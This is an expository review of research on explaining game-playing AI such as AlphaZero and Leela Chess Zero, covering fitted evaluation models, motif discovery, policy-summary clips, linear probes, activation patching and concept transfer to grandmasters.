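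Researchers can still compute the old factors for any position and fit a simple model that predicts the network's evaluation from them. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for AlphaZero with

v̂ = tanh(wᵀc + b)

where c is the list of factors, w their weights and b a constant, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, like AlphaZero's own value. They chose w and b to minimise the average absolute difference between v̂ and AlphaZero's value over 100,000 positions.

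When a model fitted to AlphaZero's evaluations used only differences in the number of pieces, its weights approached the values beginners learn, such as three pawns for a knight and five for a rook. When it used six of Stockfish's broader factors instead, material gained weight early in AlphaZero's training, and king safety, threats and mobility followed. The weights give only a rough picture of how AlphaZero evaluates positions, because a fitted model can shift weight between overlapping factors without changing its predictions much. For example, imbalance, a factor for particular combinations of pieces, got a small negative weight, but it overlaps with material.

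A common measure of fit is

r² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

where v is the engine's evaluation, v̂ is the model's prediction and v̄ is the average evaluation. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Stockfish 14.1 still contained both the older evaluation, built from named factors, and the neural one. Pálsson and Björnsson used 100,000 positions to fit a linear model that predicts the neural evaluation from the older factors. They then used Shapley values to divide the model's r² among the factors.

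| Factor | Share of r², old evaluation | Share of r², neural evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| All thirteen factors | 1.000 | 0.749 |

The last row adds up the factors' figures. The total for the old evaluation is exactly 1, because that evaluation is the sum of these factors. For the neural network, the total suggests that the factors capture about three quarters of the variation, but the paper's text says less than half and doesn't explain the difference. Both figures leave a good deal of the variation uncaptured.

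The clearest drop is in king safety, whose share falls by more than three quarters, although the network still takes king safety into account. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions in which the two evaluations disagreed about who was clearly better. The old evaluation often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network assessed the attack more realistically. The network was also better at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. An explanation built from the fitted model could therefore leave out king safety in a position where the network's evaluation depended on it.

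A high r² wouldn't guarantee good reasons either. Much of the variation between positions comes from one side having more pieces, so a model can fit well by counting them. But players often choose between two moves that leave the material equal, and a high r² may be little evidence that the model can explain that choice.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) presents BinProp, a method that explains a move by comparing it with a weaker alternative, which RGA does not do. A language model first proposes motifs, which are features that a position either has or lacks, each written as a short piece of code. BinProp keeps a motif if it is more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and doesn't overlap too much with the others. To explain a move, BinProp compares positions several moves later with positions that follow the weaker alternative,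 and selects motifs that distinguish the two groups.

The researchers then tested the selected motifs on 24 new positions for each move. In eight the player had kept the advantage, in eight the player had chosen the weaker alternative, and in eight the player had started with the right move but made a mistake later. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. The best collection, from Anthropic's model Fable 5, averaged 0.296. When the same model invented motifs for each position on the spot, it averaged 0.031, often because it picked out accidental details such as a queen on d1.

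Press and Golubev also fitted linear models to Stockfish 18's evaluation, with ten motifs and one weight for each. They checked how often a model gave the higher score to the continuation that began with Stockfish's best move. Motifs that had done better on new positions also matched Stockfish's choice more often, with a correlation of 0.66. This shows that the motifs carry information about good moves, but the researchers do not claim that the motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning.

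Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those the same language models wrote without it. They preferred BinProp's 59.9% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no overall preference. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time. Nobody tested whether the explanations improved anyone's play.

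BinProp also produced motifs for Go, including estimates of territory and of how many stones are in danger of capture. But many of the motifs that score well combine several simple ideas, as do 19 of the 20 in Fable 5's collection for chess. One of these, "concrete target", can apply because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. A player who learns that a move creates a concrete target still has to find out which of these it is.

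## Summarising a strategy by showing selected moments of play

Saliency maps and named reasons explain one move at a time, whereas a strategy summary is a short selection of situations and actions meant to show how an agent behaves overall. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare it to the videos that sports scouts put together to show what an athlete can do. Most of an agent's play is routine, so people who watched it for hours might stop paying attention before anything important happened.

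A summary of a chess engine's strategy might consist of five clips from its games. If the summary worked, a viewer would have some idea of what the engine would do in a position the clips didn't show. The problem is to choose k clips, each showing l consecutive states and the agent's action in each, with k small enough that people will watch them all.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, looks for the states in which the choice of action matters most. It measures the importance of a state s as

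I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the agent's expected reward for action a. In Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase. In an empty corridor, the direction hardly matters and I(s) is small. Next to a ghost, one direction may be fatal and I(s) is large.

The algorithm builds the summary while the agent plays:

1. It computes I(s) at every step.
2. It adds the state to the summary if there is room. If the summary is full, the new state replaces the least important one, provided the new state is more important.
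3. It makes a clip from the steps around the state, so that viewers have some context. In the experiments a clip had 40 steps, with 10 of them after the important state.
4. It skips the next 50 states, so that clips don't overlap.
5. After 50 games, it shows the five clips that remain.

The five clips could easily all show narrow escapes from the same ghost. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and can replace only that one. This allows a less important clip to stay in the summary because it shows something different.

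### When every position contains a terrible move

In this version of Pac-Man, the player has at most four moves at a time and often none of them is disastrous, whereas almost every chess position allows a terrible move. The two invented positions below illustrate the problem, with values on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1.

| Position | Best move | Second-best move | Worst move | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
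|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A level middlegame with many sound moves and one that gives away the queen | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.95 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| King and pawn against king, where one move wins and the rest draw | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

HIGHLIGHTS would rank the middlegame above the endgame, although the player only has to avoid an obvious blunder there. The endgame is a much better test of skill, and the gap between the best and second-best moves clearly identifies it. HIGHLIGHTS would give its highest scores, close to 2, to positions in which the engine is winning but could still be checkmated after a mistake.

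Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. A further difficulty with AlphaZero is that its search hardly visits terrible moves, so it has no reliable average value for them.

Later studies often use the other gap. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, write it as

Im(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

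This has its own problems in chess. If the opponent has just captured a queen, recapturing may be by far the best move, but people would learn little from watching it. A choice between two almost equally good plans could reveal a lot about an engine's style, but it would score close to zero.

### Picking the better Pac-Man

To test HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose which agent would play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they picked the better agent. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, some showed the first five clips of play, and some showed five random clips.

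With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high as with the first clips and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips were particularly misleading when the agents differed most, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir think this is because the best agent took more risks early on.

A second study, with 48 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The added diversity made a significant difference only in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, where it raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold. Many people noticed that a ghost caught the weakest agent in one of the clips.

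People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first study, participants compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

### Where two agents disagree

Separate summaries of two good agents may not show how they differ, because the same moments are important for both and both make the same choice. Amitai and Amir therefore run the two agents together. One agent, the Leader, plays, and at every step the algorithm checks what the other, the Disagreer, would have done. When their choices differ, the Disagreer plays on alone for a few steps, and then the algorithm returns to the Leader's game. The agents then swap roles and repeat the process, since the Leader determines which situations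 come up.

Most disagreements don't matter. Two drivers can overtake a car on different sides and end up in the same place, just as two chess engines can play the same moves in a different order. The algorithm therefore ranks a disagreement by where it leads:

Im = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Here s_L and s_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach after the same number of steps, and V is the sum of the two agents' valuations of a state. The algorithm first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1, because the agents may use different units. For comparing Stockfish with AlphaZero, converting centipawns into a chance of winning would probably work better, because with rescaling alone, a few enormous scores would leave the ordinary ones almost equal.

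Amitai and Amir tested the method on 74 people with three agents that played Frogger. The agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. People who saw disagreements were significantly better at picking the stronger agent in all three comparisons. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS often thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because of one clip in which it hopped between logs.

In a second study, 45 people watched agents driving on a simulated motorway and judged which of two agents had more of a given trait. Disagreement summaries did significantly better in one of the two comparisons, but mostly by luck, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane and gave a false impression of what it preferred. Such accidents are hard to rule out with only five clips.

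### Clips from which a viewer can work out the rest

A different approach is to choose the examples that would best enable someone to reconstruct the rest of the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as

max_T ρ(π̂(T, M), π*), with |T| = k

T is a set of k states with the agent's action in each, and M is a model of how a viewer generalises from examples. π̂ is the policy that M reconstructs from T, π* is the agent's actual policy, and ρ measures how similar the two are.

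The choice of summary depends on M, and the researchers tried two versions. In the first, imitation learning, the viewer expects the agent to do whatever it did in similar states. The algorithm builds the summary by repeatedly adding the example that most reduces the viewer's prediction errors on all the other states. In the second, inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer works out what rewards the agent is pursuing and then plans accordingly. Each action in the summary rules out any rewards that would have made another action better, so the algorithm looks for clips that together rule out as many possible rewards as they can.

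In computer simulations, a summary made for one kind of viewer usually worked badly for the other. The researchers then asked 147 people to study a summary and predict nine of the agent's actions. One agent chose treatments in an HIV simulator. The other moved around a gridworld, a small board where its rewards depended on the colours of the squares.

| Task | Guessing | Summary for imitation | Summary for inferring rewards |
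|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 25% | 45% | 33% |
| Gridworld | 20% | 38% | 37% |

The difference in the HIV task was significant. When asked how they had made their predictions, 78% of the participants in that task described something like imitation. In the gridworld, the type of summary made no difference, but the participants' approach apparently did. The 20 who described inferring the agent's goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation. Participants chose their own approach, though, so the more careful ones may have been those who thought about goals. Others went wrong by assuming that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by colour.

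Neither model of the viewer looks promising for a superhuman chess engine. Moving one pawn can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder, so a player who copies the move from the most similar clip will often choose a bad one. Inferring AlphaZero's reward doesn't help either, because viewers already know that it plays only to win, and they would still have to plan as well as it does to predict its moves.

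### Good moments, bad moments and ordinary ones

HIGHLIGHTS assumes that the most revealing moments are those with the most at stake. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, consider several other kinds:

- Frequent and infrequent situations, according to how often the agent has met them.
- Certain and uncertain situations, according to how consistently the agent chooses the same action.
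- Maxima and minima, which are states at least as good, or at least as bad, as any state that could come next.
- Sequences, which follow the agent's most likely path from a minimum to a maximum.

They measure uncertainty with

−Σ p_i ln p_i / ln N

where N is the number of actions and p_i is how often the agent takes action i in that state. If it takes each of four actions a quarter of the time, the result is 1. If it takes one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the result is about 0.12. For agents with neural networks, Sequeira and Gervasio suggest using the probabilities from the policy network instead, which AlphaZero could supply for any position.

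One study tested eleven kinds of summary with three Frogger agents. The first was tuned to play well. The second could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious. The third was trained with such a large penalty for drowning that it never crossed the river. Seventy-seven people, who knew the agents only as "players", judged where each one spent its time, where it needed practice, how far it could get and whether it needed help.

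None of the eleven kinds gave people an accurate picture of every agent. The researchers scored the mismatch between people's answers and the agents' real behaviour from 0 for a perfect match to 1. On the question of where the agents spent their time, clips of maxima gave a good picture of the best agent (0.09) but a very poor one of the overcautious agent (0.70). Clips of uncertain moments worked better for the overcautious agent (0.04) than for the best one (0.37). A mixture of frequent and infrequent situations showed people well where those two agents needed practice, but it did not work well for the agent that feared water.

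People who saw one clip of each of the six kinds of moment were the least confident, and they often misjudged the agents. Half of their clips showed rare, uncertain or bad moments, which may have made the agents look weaker than they were.

### Clips with reward bars

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes two studies that tested clips together with reward bars, which chart how much of each type of reward an agent expects. Four groups of participants saw either states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or states sampled at random, with or without the bars. They then tried to identify each agent's priorities. One study had 127 participants and used agents that drove on a motorway. The other had 159 participants and used Pac-Man agents, which differed, for example, in whether they gave higher priority to eating ghosts or pellets.

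The bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies. Without the bars, HIGHLIGHTS did better than random clips only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). For Pac-Man, the researchers measured importance by the gap between the best and second-best actions, because this version of the game has nine actions and the agents mostly ignored the redundant ones.

HIGHLIGHTS did not significantly improve on the bars overall, but it may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows how often people assessed this agent correctly.

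| | Randomly sampled states | States chosen by HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Without bars | 18% | 26% |
| With bars | 44% | 55% |

The confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap, so the gain from 44% to 55% could be due to chance. The groups with bars also saw still images, while the others watched videos. The researchers concede that the bars may have suited the task too well. A chart of the rewards an agent expects nearly reveals the answer to a question about which reward it prefers. Even so, people with bars were no more satisfied or confident than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos.

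### Replacing the clips with a description

Viewers of clips have to find the pattern in the agent's play themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) instead used a language model to describe it in writing. A program with fixed rules turned everything the agent observed and did into plain English. The researchers then gave GPT-4 Turbo the record of 50 games and a description of the task, and asked it to summarise the policy. They generated ten summaries, compared their meanings numerically, and kept the one fifth closest to the average. Summaries nearer the average tended to be too general, and those further away included too many details from particular games.

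Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the model's points, counting partial matches as half. All three students who assessed one agent rejected the model's claim that the agent frequently checked nearby squares for walls.

The researchers then compared the written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people. The agents searched a gridworld for a key to unlock a door. After seeing both kinds of summary, 75.5% of participants preferred the text. But when they had to match a summary to one of three short videos of agents, the text gave them no significant advantage on any of the three questions.

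Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. One thought that it revealed the "code that the agent is using", such as a rule to turn right at every wall. However, the language model had only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, with no access to the network that chose the actions. Any reason it gave was therefore a guess from the agent's behaviour, as a viewer's would be. People may have preferred the text partly because it seemed to be based on the agent's internal workings.

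### From Pac-Man to chess

Most of these studies used Pac-Man, Frogger, simulated driving or gridworlds, and many of the agents were deliberately made mediocre. Newer work often uses similar settings. For example, *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) had people judge agents in a gridworld with coloured balls and lava. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends summaries to teams of agents, but tested them with only 20 people, who rated the new summaries as slightly more complete than a simpler kind and no better in other respects.

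Saulières lists 13 works that summarise a policy with sequences of play. A brief literature search found no test of this approach on a superhuman agent in any game. The closest work is by Schut and colleagues, who chose positions to teach grandmasters particular concepts, not to summarise how AlphaZero plays. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) study chess in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, but they turn sequences of play into executable programs instead of selecting clips.

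The results may not carry over to superhuman programs. Anyone can see that a ghost has caught Pac-Man, so a few clips are enough to form an opinion of the agent. With a superhuman chess engine, viewers may not be able to tell whether a move was brilliant or a mistake, so each clip would need its own explanation.

The studies also measured how well people understood the agent, by having them judge which agent was better, what an agent preferred, where it struggled or what it would do next. One study of Pong used clips of critical moments to measure how much people trusted the agent. In the experiments with Pac-Man, Frogger, driving and gridworlds, participants were not asked to play the game themselves after watching.

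Predicting the agent's actions comes closest to a test of playing strength, because anyone who could reliably predict a superhuman engine's moves could also play them. But it is very difficult. Participants in Lage and colleagues' HIV task had only four treatments to choose from and were right 45% of the time with the better summary, while a chess player often has thirty or more legal moves.

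## Testing whether game networks represent human concepts

Clips and descriptions of an agent's behavior can't show whether its network contains anything like a player's idea of king safety. To find out, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the position to its output. Each layer of the network turns one long list of numbers into another. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, with 16,384 activations after each. People can't interpret these lists just by reading them, so researchers use a linear probe, a simple model for predicting a human concept from the activations.

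### How a linear probe works

To test a network for king safety, a researcher would:

1. Label a large set of positions with a king-safety score c. Older versions of Stockfish can supply one. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player has both bishops, the label is 1 or 0.
2. Run the positions through the network and record the activations z of one layer.
3. Fit a model that predicts c from z, leaving the network itself unchanged.
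4. Test the model on new positions.
5. Repeat the process on a baseline, such as the same network before training.

The model is a weighted sum:

g(z) = wᵀz + b

For yes-or-no concepts, the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns this sum into a probability. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues chose the weights w and the constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ_n (g(z_n) − c_n)² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

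The first term is the average squared error over N positions. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. The same researchers also fitted a model in the opposite direction, predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from the concepts.

The baseline matters because a probe can read some concepts directly from the board. For example, it can count pawns from the network's input, so success at counting them in a later layer doesn't show that training had any effect. A weighted sum over the squares can't determine whether a player can capture the enemy queen, because that depends on where the pieces are relative to each other. If a probe for this fails on the input and on the untrained network but succeeds on the trained one, training has made the information easier to extract.

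### Which concepts the probes could read

McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. They probed for the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation and for 116 other concepts that they programmed themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They probed every layer at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps.

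For many concepts, the probes had low accuracy until about training step 32,000. After that, accuracy rose quickly from layer to layer and usually levelled off around layer 10. A second training run gave similar results.

| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from step 64,000 onwards |
| Whether the player can capture the enemy queen | High accuracy, rising over the first layers |
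| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy rising throughout the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and imbalance | A peak in an early layer, then a steep fall |
| Number of pawns on the same colour as a bishop | Low accuracy even at its peak |

The result for checkmate threats suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before any tree search begins. The fall for threats and imbalance may mean that later layers use the information and then discard it, or that they store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

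Most of the concepts that the probes failed to read concern pawns. AlphaZero may still take pawn structure into account. There are usually more pawns than other pieces on the board, and a probe restricted to a few activations may not be able to track them all.

A probe can score imperfectly because the network evaluates some positions differently from the label. McGrath and colleagues looked at the test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the probe's prediction was much too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such exchanges because its search plays them out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network apparently has to account for the remaining moves.

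Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of material, the version from step 32,000 had a solid one, and the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety. Material and king safety gained weight in the same order in the model fitted to AlphaZero's evaluation.

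### Stockfish, Go and Hex

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson probed Stockfish's network and found that it emphasises dynamic concepts. Tomlin and colleagues probed for concepts in Go, using keywords from players' move-by-move commentary as labels. Pálsson and Björnsson report in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024) that the later layers represented these keywords best, while the earlier layers were better for simple patterns of stones.

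In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. A basic pattern is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and the pieces still connect. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed an AlphaZero-style program for nine such patterns. The program represented a pattern best in its final layers when the pattern could win the game at once, and in its middle layers when the pattern mattered only in the long term.

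As a baseline, they scrambled the boards by moving every cell to a new place, using the same rearrangement for all the boards, and trained new probes on the result. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. Subtracting the probes' accuracy on scrambled boards from their accuracy on ordinary boards gives an estimate of how much the network's knowledge of Hex contributes to the probes' accuracy.

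### From "present" to "used"

A network can contain information that has no effect on its move. Lovering and colleagues therefore also built 100 test boards for each concept. In the test for the bridge, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the program loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all the patterns that help a player connect. The full program, which includes search, began passing earlier in training than the policy network did on its own, which suggests that search found the patterns first and the network then learned them. But the researchers didn't show that a failure to represent a pattern causes mistakes in using it.

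Pálsson and Björnsson tested how important a concept was by retraining Stockfish's network without any positions that contained it. Each retrained network then played 9,000 games against a normally trained one.

| Positions left out of training | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
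| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns are on dark squares | 1.8 (not significant) |

Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well, although leaving the bishop pair out of training lowered the network's Elo twice as much. Across the six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss in Elo was 0.69. The loss in Elo correlated more strongly with how much a probe's accuracy fell when the network had never seen the concept, at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for probes that were small neural networks. Six concepts are very few for estimating a correlation, and leaving out positions may also remove other things the network could usefully learn.

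### Looking ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

A more direct test is to change a network's activations and see whether its move changes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. They studied only its policy network, without tree search. This network keeps a separate set of activations for each square.

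In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, something about the rook move should already be present on h4. The researchers tested this with activation patching:

1. They made a second version of the position with one small change that spoils the solution.
2. They ran both versions through the network.
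3. They ran the original again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the spoiled version.
4. They measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell, where the log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

In layer 10, patching the square where White's second move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, patching the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

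They also found an attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares, that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Setting one of its attention weights to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict where White's second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

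The puzzles were far from typical positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Their experiments therefore show that the network looks ahead in some difficult tactical positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. The researchers also followed only one line of play per puzzle, whereas search involves comparing several. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the network has learned to search.

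Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines. Counting both sides' moves, he found effects from the fifth move and weak ones from the seventh, which seems to be near the network's limit. The results varied greatly with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner's team had found matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares of one line often led the network to choose the other, which is some evidence that it considers more than one.

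### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek fed each layer's activations directly into the part of Leela that selects the move, to see what the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

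Jenner's tests, repeated on 8,648 of these positions, showed that the look-ahead was still working. The squares of future moves still mattered, and probes could predict the later move with up to 79% accuracy. But the final output usually replaced a forcing move, such as a sacrifice with check, with a quiet one. The last layers gave more weight to the player's own safety and less to attack.

To test whether the errors came from giving too much weight to reducing the opponent's threats, the researchers found the change in activations that would increase this weight and shifted layer 13's activations in the opposite direction. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. The full engine also finds the forgotten solutions when given enough tree search.

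A probe might correctly detect a sacrifice and the checkmate that follows it in a position where the network plays something else. Detecting a concept with a probe may therefore not explain the network's move.

### Concepts when the pieces start elsewhere

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested whether a chess network still represents human concepts in unfamiliar positions. The network has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without search, but it plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The researchers trained probes for six concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, on standard positions, then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts.

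The abstract gives a 10–20% drop in accuracy, but the drops in the results table are smaller, from about 1 to 12 percentage points. For knight outposts, the best method's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Accuracy also declined with depth, from up to 85% in early layers to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers become "alien".

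The network's poor play in Chess960 supports the first conclusion, but the probe results add less support than they seem to. A probe trained on standard chess may have learned to rely on where pieces usually stand. There were only 40 Chess960 positions per concept, so probes trained on those alone had little training data. The later layers might also still contain the concepts in a form these probes couldn't detect.

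### How far to trust a probe

Pálsson and Björnsson showed that a linear probe can miss information that a network contains. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. As training went on, a linear probe got worse at detecting from these numbers whether White had a queen, even though the reconstructed positions showed that the numbers still contained this information. A small neural network used as a probe did not have this problem.

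However, a more powerful probe may learn the concept on its own. A large network given the raw board and enough examples could learn to recognise a fork without any help from the engine. McGrath and colleagues preferred simple probes for this reason. Tests on untrained networks and scrambled boards help show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning, but neither can rule out a confounder, which is something else in the network that usually accompanies the concept. For example, a probe for king safety might only be detecting whether the queens are still on the board.

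The labels also depend on human judgment. Stockfish's threat score depends partly on how serious its programmers thought each threat was, so a low r² could mean either that AlphaZero misses threats or that it weighs them differently.

Probing finds only concepts that someone has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the 2025 version of Schut and colleagues' study, argues that viewing a machine through human knowledge limits what people can discover, and searches for concepts without human labels. McGrath and colleagues began such a search by splitting AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns, but most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained.

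### What players can take from this

Schut and colleagues tested whether four grandmasters could learn new concepts from AlphaZero. But none of the studies that looked for familiar concepts or look-ahead in networks tested whether players improve after learning the findings. They are probably most directly useful to people who write explanations. If a network represents threats of checkmate, a comment that mentions them could at least be faithful to the network, and some commentary programs now use concepts found by probing. But a probe only detects concepts in a position, and a player usually wants to know why one move is better than another.

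McGrath and colleagues made one discovery that players could use immediately. They trained AlphaZero four times and compared the four networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez opening (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5). Before any search, two of the networks gave 3...Nf6 a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave 3...a6 more than 85%. Many experts consider the moves equally good, but a player who consulted only one of these networks could easily have concluded that the other move was inferior.

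## Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

If AlphaZero owes part of its strength to ideas that nobody has named, probes for familiar concepts won't find them. Schut and colleagues searched for such ideas, then tried to teach what they found to four grandmasters, all former or current world champions. Their preprint came out in 2023, and PNAS published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

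### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut's team writes H for all human chess knowledge and M for all the chess knowledge encoded in the machine. Ideas such as material and king safety are in both, and most earlier research on game networks stayed within this overlap. The team wanted M − H, the machine's knowledge that humans lack. Their best-known example of such knowledge is AlphaGo's move 37.

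M − H could be empty, since AlphaZero might win by calculation alone. To look for evidence that it isn't, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They put each set of activations in a matrix with one row per position and computed the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions in which the rows vary. They used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

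| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, the network's representations of AlphaZero's games vary in about 5% more directions than those of human games, which means they have a higher rank. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy part of the network, the difference is about 3.5%. The board positions don't account for this, since the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. The researchers treat rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts, and they searched these two layers for concepts.

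The rank is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a direction in the activations need not be an idea that anyone could use. The network also learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it may simply draw finer distinctions among positions like those it trained on.

### From two lines of play to a vector

Schut's team defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge" that should help with some task and contain nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a concept vector, a direction in the network's activity that they take to stand for one concept. The vector is a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer. A position's score for the concept is the weighted sum of those activations, as with a probe.

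A probe gets its numbers from labelled positions, whereas these come from AlphaZero's own preferences. When its tree search ends, AlphaZero has a line of play that it prefers and many others that it examined and rated lower. If the preferred line serves some purpose, such as making the pieces more active, the positions along it should score higher for that purpose than the positions along a worse line. The researchers therefore look for the vector that solves this problem:

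minimise ‖v‖₁ = Σ_i |v_i|

such that vᵀz_t⁺ ≥ vᵀz_{t,j}⁻ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

Here z_t⁺ is the list of activations t moves into the chosen line, and z_{t,j}⁻ is the list at the same depth in a worse line that branches off after j moves. T is the length of the lines. T̃ is usually T − 5, so that even a worse line that branches off late runs for several moves. As in McGrath's probes, the researchers try to leave out whatever is irrelevant by minimising the absolute values of the weights, which keeps most of them at zero.

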